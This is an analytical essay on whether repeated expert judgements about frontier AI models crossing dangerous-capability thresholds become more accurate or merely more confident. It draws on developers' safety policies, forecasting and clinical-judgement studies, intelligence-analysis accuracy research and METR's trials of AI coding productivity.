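# Calibration of Repeated Expert Judgements about AI Capability Thresholds

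## What a threshold judgement is, and when it counts as calibrated

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies naming abilities they would treat as dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, or doing the work of AI researchers. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability that a developer or regulator defines in advance and at which the developer must adopt stronger safeguards. No instrument directly measures whether a model has reached a threshold, so experts examine test results and the model's work, debate with colleagues, and say whether they believe it has.

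A threshold judgement is an expert's stated belief, ideally a probability, that a given model has crossed a given threshold. An evaluator is anyone who makes such judgements, inside the developer or outside it. Evaluators make them often because new models arrive every few months and test results for each one arrive over weeks. Whether this repetition makes the judgements more accurate or only makes the evaluators more confident depends on what they repeat and on what it means for a judgement to be right.

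### Two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each. A model at the High level significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

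A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits), at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The judgement depends heavily on how an expert interprets "many" and "hardened". For example, an expert who has watched a model break one modern browser still has to decide how far that counts towards many critical systems.

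The number in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does not make the threshold much easier to apply. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold is met in either of two cases. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would otherwise have expected and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to steepen further.

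Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of training by nine in an ordinary year. A year at double the rate would therefore multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), rather than 18. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 after readers noticed that it could refer to either researcher output or the rate of progress.

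The words "or expect" make the judgement partly a forecast, and in November 2026 this led Anthropic to reach two different verdicts a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that accompanied its release, Anthropic found that the threshold had not been crossed. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, compares the two verdicts and argues that current models already meet the threshold.

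In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that several parties should help set thresholds, but disagreed on exactly how to set them.

### Who decides, and what follows

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which considers the scores but is not bound by them. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, for instance by outside specialists. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. At Anthropic, staff specialists draft the assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive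 and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, make the final decision.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company reached such a finding. Anthropic had relied on a set of automated research tasks for a rule-out, a finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. Models that failed the tasks lacked abilities they would need to cross it. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic had to rely on the trend in benchmark scores, a survey of 18 people and its staff's daily experience of the model's mistakes. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and described the decisive point as a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer. It held this conclusion with less confidence than for any model before it, but did not say how much in numbers. Anthropic later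 wrote that it held its judgement on biological weapons for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which could mean anything from 60% to 95% confidence.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has crossed". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for Astra, a model then in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stressed this was preliminary and not a classification, but paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that by September the company had moved to the stronger finding. A developer can reasonably take precautions when the probability that a model has crossed a threshold is only 10%, if the harm is bad enough. Anthropic put safeguards against biological misuse on Mythos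 Preview while saying it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower of its two biological thresholds. Readers therefore cannot reliably infer the probability of a crossing from the precautions a developer takes.

The verdicts have different consequences at the two companies. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model or continues developing a Critical one. Under the 2025 text, it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting that text in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's automated-research threshold does not stop anything by itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company commits at that point to pursue goals from its published roadmap. They include ambitious security research and comprehensive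 logs of its AI development, along with risk reports that at least one disinterested outsider reviews.

Outsiders so far only comment on these decisions, but demand for outside evaluators grew quickly in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California's governor signed two laws in September, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with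 frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Evaluators' working conditions are poor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed on five business days with Astra but got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The California legislator behind both laws told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators speak of being careful about what they say because they want the companies to let them back in. If all evaluators feel that pressure, hiring more of them will not cancel out its effect.

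### Right, sure and calibrated

Suppose an evaluator judges ten different models and each time gives an 80% probability that the model has crossed a threshold. If eight of the ten had in fact crossed it, the evaluator was calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the judgements prove true. If only five had, the evaluator was overconfident, because the stated probability was 30 percentage points higher than the share of models that had crossed. The evaluator's confidence was 80% in both scenarios, but accuracy, the share of models on which the evaluator leaned the right way, was 80% in the first and 50% in the second.

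Evaluators can also be overconfident that a model has not crossed a threshold. An evaluator who gives each of ten models a 20% chance of having crossed, when five turn out to have done so, is just as overconfident. This error is probably more harmful, because developers will have left those five models with weaker safeguards than they needed.

An evaluator can be calibrated without being useful. Five of the ten models in the earlier example had crossed the threshold, so someone who answered 50% for every model would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell the models apart. A better evaluator gives 80% to five of the models, four of which had crossed, and 20% to the other five, one of which had. These probabilities match the share that had crossed in each group, so this evaluator is calibrated too, and leans the right way on eight of the ten models. The second evaluator has better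 discrimination, which is how well a judge gives higher probabilities to true cases than to false ones. A developer needs discrimination to identify which models to worry about and calibration to know how much to worry.

Ten cases is a small sample, though. Suppose the cases are independent. If an evaluator's 80% judgements are true 80% of the time, five or fewer of the ten will still prove true about one time in 30. If they are true only half the time, eight or more will prove true about one time in 18. In practice, the cases are hardly ever independent. Tests of models from one developer, run by the same people with the same software, are open to shared error, which is a cause of error common to several tests or experts that repetition does not average away.

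### Three kinds of repetition

Re-asking means putting the same question to the same experts again, with no new tests of the model or new facts about it. If their answers improve, it is because they thought harder, noticed that they had misread the question, or heard what others had to say.

Further testing means gathering new evidence about the same model and then revising the judgement, but the new evidence may all be biased in the same direction. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and the software around it, and is unrelated to eliciting experts' views. If that effort falls short in the same way in five tests, all five will underrate the model. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what the model can do.

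Whether a new model crosses a threshold is a new question, even when the method of judging it stays the same. The verdict on the previous model is at best a starting point. A method that worked on that model may also have stopped working, as Anthropic's research tasks did with Mythos Preview.

Different kinds of repeated assessment are easy to confuse. If a company reports that five assessments all found the threshold had not been crossed, it might have asked the same staff five times, run five tests on one model, or cleared five models in a row. Those results would deserve quite different amounts of trust.

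### Why a calibrated judge cannot foresee the next revision

Whenever a calibrated judge returns to the same question about the same model, they cannot foresee the direction of their next revision. This follows from simple counting, although people often feel that they know which way the evidence is heading.

Say that an evaluator gives a model a 30% probability of having crossed the cybersecurity threshold, and that a hard hacking test is due next week. The evaluator thinks the model has a 25% chance of passing. A pass would raise the probability to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. Now imagine 200 models in exactly this position:

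| | Has crossed | Has not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Fails the test | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the 50 that pass, 45 have crossed, which is 90%. Of the 150 that fail, 15 have, which is 10%. The test sorts the 60 models that have crossed into two rows, but it cannot change how many there are, so the average over the rows has to come back to 60 in 200, or 30%. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

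P(crossed) = P(pass) × P(crossed | pass) + P(fail) × P(crossed | fail)

0.30 = 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10

The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the probabilities the evaluator may hold next week, each weighted by its chance of occurring. If a test has more than two possible results, the right side has more terms, but the equality still holds.

Under this rule, a calibrated judge can know which way an estimate will probably move, as long as the expected change is zero. In the example, the evaluator knows that a fall is three times as likely as a rise, but the fall would be 20 points and the rise 60, so the two balance (0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60). Someone who says 30% today but expects, on average, to say 50% after the test already has reasons for 50% and should say 50% now.

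In Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview, one of the 18 participants thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of getting there with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall in a clarifying dialogue, as they had at the previous release, but it had not held one this time. This came close to breaking the rule, because if the company expected a fall, its own estimate should already have been below the raw survey figures. Perhaps it was. Either way, nobody at the company fully believed the raw figures. A dialogue can also change how respondents interpret the question, in which case the second answer is partly an answer to a different question.

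The rule also gives us a way to check an evaluator's probabilities without knowing the truth. We track how the evaluator revises the probability for each model, then average the revisions across many models. If they are upward on average, the early probabilities were too low. Passing the check proves little, since an evaluator who always says 30% also passes. The rule does allow probabilities to rise from one model to the next, because each model is a separate question.

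### Why the truth seldom comes out

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an evaluator who gives an 80% probability that a model has crossed a threshold may never learn whether it had. This is partly because developers act on the judgement. If they add safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have crossed the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the harms it guards against have never happened.

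It is also easier to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't. Breaking into a hardened system shows that a model has the capability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different tools or prompts. Later evidence can overturn a judgement that a model is below the threshold but can hardly ever confirm it, so any record of settled cases will overrepresent crossings.

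Sometimes the quantity in the definition is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values both below and above Anthropic's threshold of 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless read her colleagues' findings as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Few outsiders can settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating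 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. When a revision changes a definition, judgements made under the old and new versions should not be counted together.

No published study appears to score repeated threshold judgements against known outcomes, so the evidence on whether repetition helps is indirect. Some of it comes from episodes that companies and evaluators documented in 2025 and 2026, and some from comparing AI experts' predictions with later measurements. The oldest evidence comes from fields such as clinical psychology and horse racing, where researchers could give people more and more information and check their judgements against the right answer.

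## When more information raises confidence but not accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the life history of a real patient in four instalments. Eight were practising clinical psychologists and the rest were students, most of them graduate students in psychology. The first instalment was a few lines about the man's age and work, and the later ones covered his childhood, education and adult life. After each instalment the readers answered the same 25 questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right.

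| | First instalment | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |

The readers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 7 points after the first instalment and by 25 points after the last. Their accuracy had not risen significantly, and the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that more than 90% of them were overconfident by the end.

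However, Oskamp's readers never did much better than guessing, perhaps because the life history held few clues to those 25 questions. If so, the experiment would show that people don't notice when their reading isn't helping them, which is a narrower finding than information being useless. The experiment also involved only one patient.

### Horses and ball games

Paul Slovic, another psychologist, studied eight people with more practice at their task, expert handicappers who predict horse races from the horses' past performances. He described the work in a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Big Al's blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reproduces the passage. Each handicapper picked from a list of 88 facts about a horse the five they would most want to know, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. They then ranked the horses in past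 races, with names removed, using five facts per horse and then progressively more.

On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three of them got worse with more facts, two got better and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. With so few people, the split between better and worse could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence is less likely to be, since it happened in all eight.

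The handicappers chose their favourite facts first, so the later facts were likely to add less. The same applies to an evaluation team that runs its most informative tests first. Slovic's and Oskamp's studies also share a flaw. Participants judged the same cases again each time they received more information, so some of their extra confidence may have come from repetition rather than the new facts.

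*The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) avoided that problem by comparing different groups of people. All participants predicted professional basketball games from the teams' win records and half-time scores, and half of them also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate. People who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they liked to bet on familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

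Extra detail can make predictions worse even when people supply it themselves. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants, in which people who predicted the details of a game, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting who would win. An evaluator who spends a week working out how a model might attack a power grid could be making the same mistake, though sports predictions differ greatly from security work.

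*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports less dramatic results. In three studies, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information, so accuracy may have risen too. One of the studies tested experts on college football, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The safest general conclusion is probably that extra information often helps a little, but people think it has helped much more than it has.

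### Judging the same case twice

Slovic also had his handicappers judge races a second time and compared the two rankings. He counted how often they changed their pick for first place, how many of the five ranks they changed, and how far the horses moved. The two rankings differed considerably on all three measures, and they differed more when the handicappers had more information, even though that information made the handicappers more confident.

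This matters for accuracy because two opposite verdicts on the same question can't both be right. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 files on different models, then reads them again some months later with no new evidence, and reverses the verdict on 20. For each of those 20 models, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. That makes at least 20 wrong verdicts out of 200, so the evaluator's accuracy over both rounds cannot exceed 90%. In general, if d is the share of verdicts that the evaluator reverses:

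accuracy over both rounds ≤ 1 − d/2

The evaluator's real accuracy may be much lower than this limit, since they could have been wrong both times about any of the other 80 models. But a developer can calculate the limit without knowing which models had crossed the threshold, so this is one of the few accuracy checks a developer could run today. Evaluators would have to judge old files again with the model's name removed, once enough time had passed for them to forget their first answers.

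Slovic blamed random error and systematic bias, which he thought often make people depart from their own policies without noticing. More facts would probably increase the random error, because a person can weigh five facts in roughly the same way each time, but with 40 will give more weight to whichever ones they happen to notice that day.

### How the surplus confidence builds up

Later facts often repeat earlier ones. A horse's recent finishing positions and its recent times both reflect how fast it is, so someone who has seen one learns little from the other. People who count both as new information can grow more confident without becoming much more accurate.

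In the previous section's hacking test, a pass raised the probability that a model had crossed the threshold from 30% to 90%, because passes were 21 times as common among models that had crossed it (45 of 60) as among those that had not (5 of 140).

Suppose the model passes a second test that is just as hard. If the two tests have nothing in common except that both depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold, the second pass multiplies the odds by 21 again, from 9 to 1 to 189 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. But if the second test is the first one reworded, every model that passes one will pass the other. The same 50 models pass both, 45 of them have crossed, and the right probability is still 90%. An evaluator who treats the second pass as new evidence will expect to be wrong about one in 190 of these models, but will be wrong about one in ten.

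Most real tests partly overlap in what they measure, and evaluators rarely know by how much. Two duplicate tests will always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence, but to someone reading the results it looks like confirmation from two separate sources. Tests that measure different things will sometimes conflict, which makes people less confident even though they may learn more from the combined results.

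The three kinds of evidence behind Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview may not have been independent either. The people in its survey had probably worked with the model and seen its benchmark scores. If so, their answers partly repeated the other two kinds of evidence, the benchmark trend and the staff's daily experience.

Double counting may plausibly explain the experiments' results, but none of them measured how much of the excess confidence it caused. Tsai and colleagues suggest instead that people can combine only so much information and don't allow for this limit when judging their confidence. This would apply even if every fact were new. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, the team names gave basketball fans new information but drew their attention away from better evidence. Removing duplicate tests would help with double counting but do little about the other two problems.

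### Forecasters whose confidence keeps pace

Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a study of meteorologists whose stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained, and psychologists have cited such forecasters as a model of good calibration ever since.

Amateurs' confidence can come close to matching their accuracy, even on political questions. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. One of the 344 questions was whether a certain cardinal would be the next pope. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome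 they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time.

Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached. Confidence stayed slightly too high throughout, but the gap did not widen as it had for Oskamp's readers, so more information does not always increase overconfidence.

Part of the rise in accuracy needed no skill, however. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes the only new information was that time had passed. For example, whether two countries will sign a treaty by 1 March gets easier to predict every day that they don't sign. Whether a model had crossed a capability threshold was already settled when testing began, so that judgement doesn't get easier with time unless someone learns something new.

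When the volunteers were completely certain of a forecast, it came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts they made with 95% confidence (90%). The certain forecasts did especially badly when people made them soon after a question opened. An evaluator should therefore probably be wary of ruling out a threshold completely in the first week of testing.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions from the tournament's four years. They found that accurate forecasters tended to change their probabilities often and by small amounts. Those who tended to change a forecast when they returned to it, rather than confirm it, also improved more over time.

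This doesn't prove that small steps cause accuracy, because people who follow the news closely would both revise often and know more. An experiment within the tournament provides slightly stronger evidence. Its organisers randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour of training, and they report in an article for Scientific American that the trained group revised more often, in smaller steps, and more accurately. But the training may have improved accuracy in some other way and changed the revisions as a side effect. An evaluator would also gain nothing by moving from 30% to 32% to 34% without new evidence, just to look like a good forecaster.

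In *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013), by contrast, participants who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views tended to collect more information before making an estimate, and those who collected more did better. The paper limits this finding to cases where the available information predicts the outcome. That may be the main difference from Oskamp's experiment, in which the readers couldn't choose what to read and the file may not have contained the answers.

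### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysis is more like AI evaluation than weather forecasting is. Analysts use incomplete evidence to assess what others can do and intend to do, and governments act on what they write.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts later coded the outcomes. Of the forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The analysts tended to be underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, senior analysts had a 95% chance of giving the higher probability to the event that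 happened, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

Two groups of forecasts are missing from these figures. About 16% had no number, because the analyst had used a word as vague as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% were too loosely worded for the coders to say clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes checked how much these groups could have changed the scores and found that the scores would still have been good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they converted 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the analysts had simply chosen easy topics.

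National security officials did far worse in a larger study. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) covers more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better if they had answered 50% to every question. They had some ability to tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled it out.

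Most of these questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A threshold judgement is also mostly about a present fact, so evaluators can't assume that overconfidence only affects people who predict the future.

The large difference between analysts and officials could come from how they made their judgements. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly and on their own. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their forecasts before they were counted. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their assessments to sceptical readers. The two results are compatible if intuitive judgements are badly overconfident and a good review process corrects them, though no study has compared the same people's quick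 judgements with their reviewed ones.

Friedman also describes a study by Nicholas Miller that is closer to the subject of capability thresholds. Miller examined 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but their quality improved over time. This is encouraging for people who repeatedly judge whether someone is about to acquire a dangerous capability. But the study covers a long series of different cases, so it provides little evidence about what happens when people reassess the same case.

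### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions work well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when each of them was right. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

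A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player never knows the next card, but good play reliably improves the odds. Practice is also not enough by itself. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience provides accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. In an unpredictable task, good judgements often turn out badly and poor ones well, so people learn the wrong lessons.

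Weather forecasters fit this account because they see the same kinds of weather many times and find out the next day whether they were right. Oskamp's readers studied one patient's case in instalments and got no feedback on their mistakes in between.

The handicappers fit less well, because horse races have some regularity and bettors learn the result within minutes. Yet the handicappers gained confidence from facts that did not help them, probably because they got feedback on their bets but not on their methods. A handicapper who studies 40 facts and wins never finds out that five would have worked as well. Evaluators would have the same problem even if they learned the truth about every model, because they still would not know which of their tests had been worth running.

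Feedback doesn't fully explain the good performers either. The Good Judgment Project regularly scored its forecasters, but they were well calibrated from the start, and Moore and colleagues found no significant improvement with years of experience. The Canadian analysts did well although their organisation had no systematic feedback on accuracy. Perhaps people need feedback to get good at telling true cases from false ones, but can avoid overconfidence with something less, such as knowing that someone will check.

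Some evidence suggests that scoring and training reduce overconfidence. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, political experts had no regular scores, training or rewards for accuracy, and they were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, and by over 20 on long-term questions in their own fields. In the Good Judgment Project, where everyone knew that their forecasts would be scored, even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points. An hour of training reduced this to 2.0, and trained people in teams averaged 0.7. The two groups differed in other ways, including how far ahead they were forecasting, so scoring may not explain all of the improvement. In Friedman's survey, officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence also did better than those who did not, although on average they still did worse than someone who always answered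 50%.

### How threshold judgements compare

Evaluators of AI models only partly meet the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Model performance follows regular patterns, and a specialist who has tested a dozen models will have a fair idea of how the next will do on a familiar benchmark. But a threshold judgement depends on the relationship between test results and a dangerous ability in the real world, and that relationship can change, as it did for Anthropic's research tasks with Mythos Preview. An evaluator with years of experience of the old pattern might be slow to notice the change.

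The shortage of feedback is more serious. Benchmark scores arrive quickly, so evaluators can learn how well they predict scores, but not how well they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Feedback on crossings is also lopsided, because a crossing is much easier to confirm than its absence. Evaluators who hear only about the crossings they missed will learn to raise their probabilities, and will never find out when they have raised them too far.

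Evaluators could get about as much practice as the Canadian analysts, who made 1,514 forecasts over about six years, or roughly 17 a year each. An evaluator who judged six models a year in three areas of ability would make 18 judgements a year. Over a few years, these could add up to a useful record if the evaluator wrote down a probability each time and someone could later establish the truth. Developers have full control over whether probabilities are written down. A judgement that Anthropic holds only "with some uncertainty" could not be scored as written, which was also true of 16% of the Canadian forecasts.

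A record would also make it possible to correct the judgements. Because the Canadian analysts were consistently underconfident, Mandel and Barnes could replace each probability with a more extreme one from the same scale, so that 75% became 90%. This cut the average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Copying it would be risky for AI evaluators, because if their judgements are overconfident, as those of Friedman's officials were, more extreme probabilities would increase the error.

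Evaluators may most resemble the Canadian analysts in having to defend their conclusions to colleagues and company leaders. But the analysts made no policy, and their readers had reason to complain about any serious mistake. A developer eager to release a model will question a finding that the model has crossed a threshold more closely than a finding that it has not. Outside evaluators who want to be invited back may feel the same pressure. Answering to such an audience could still make people careful, but mainly about the conclusion the audience doesn't want to hear.

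## Checking how often AI experts have been right

Evaluators may never learn whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, but they and other AI experts also make predictions that someone can check within months or years. They predict how models will score on benchmarks, how much faster programmers will work with AI, and whether a chatbot will help novices in a laboratory. Before relying on people's threshold judgements, a developer can check how those people did on these easier questions. Experts have a poor record so far, having expected too little of AI on some questions and too much on others.

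### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, mostly bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.

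The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's models of the time. They reported how long they worked on each task and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Because the coin decided which tasks got AI, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard, apart from luck. METR corrected for some of the luck by using the developers' own predictions as a measure of difficulty:

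log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI)

Here the variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict this change, and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

| | Time taken with AI, compared with time without |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% shorter |
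| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | 38% shorter |
| Developers' prediction before the work | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The outside experts' error is partly understandable, since earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programmers by 21% to 56% on set exercises.

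The developers' estimate after the work is the most important number here. Before the trial they were guessing about tools that many of them had never used (only 44% had tried Cursor), but by the later estimate they had each done about 30 hours of work. That experience reduced their error only from 43 percentage points to 39. Evaluators also base threshold judgements partly on working with the model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

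The developers probably learned so little because they did each task only once. A developer who finished a task in two hours with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it, so nothing contradicted the impression that AI had helped. The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some also said the work felt easier, which they may have mistaken for speed.

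The tasks they expected to take longer still tended to take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6). They could also tell where AI would be more useful. It slowed them most on the tasks where they expected the least help, and did not slow them on those where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they overestimated how much it would help across the whole range. An evaluator who made the same error could rank five models correctly by ability and still be wrong about which of them had crossed a threshold.

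The trial had only sixteen developers, and they worked on code they knew extremely well, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general. The models are also long out of date, so the trial is now more useful as evidence of how people judge AI than of what AI can do.

### What has changed since 2025

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened the original developers' tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It estimated that AI shortened the new developers' tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

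METR does not trust these numbers, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

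Developers who say that AI makes them faster are now probably right. We don't know whether they are right about how much faster, because the people whose estimates most need checking won't give up AI for a trial.

Other methods give a very wide range. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to estimate that the tasks they gave it were done 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because someone who saves 90% of the time on the tasks they hand to AI does not necessarily produce ten times as much of value.

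METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of weeks, but if the project hardly needs a dashboard, the researcher's work is worth little more than before. The median answer to the single question about speed was 3x, while the medians for three different questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

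The respondents recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both findings could be true, since the two groups were different people doing different work, but the developers in the trial had also believed they were seeing a gain of about that size.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work in only two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was also far from random.

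METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers. If so, people can correct their estimates once they know how accurate people like them have been. But METR's staff may have corrected too far, or AI may help less with their work.

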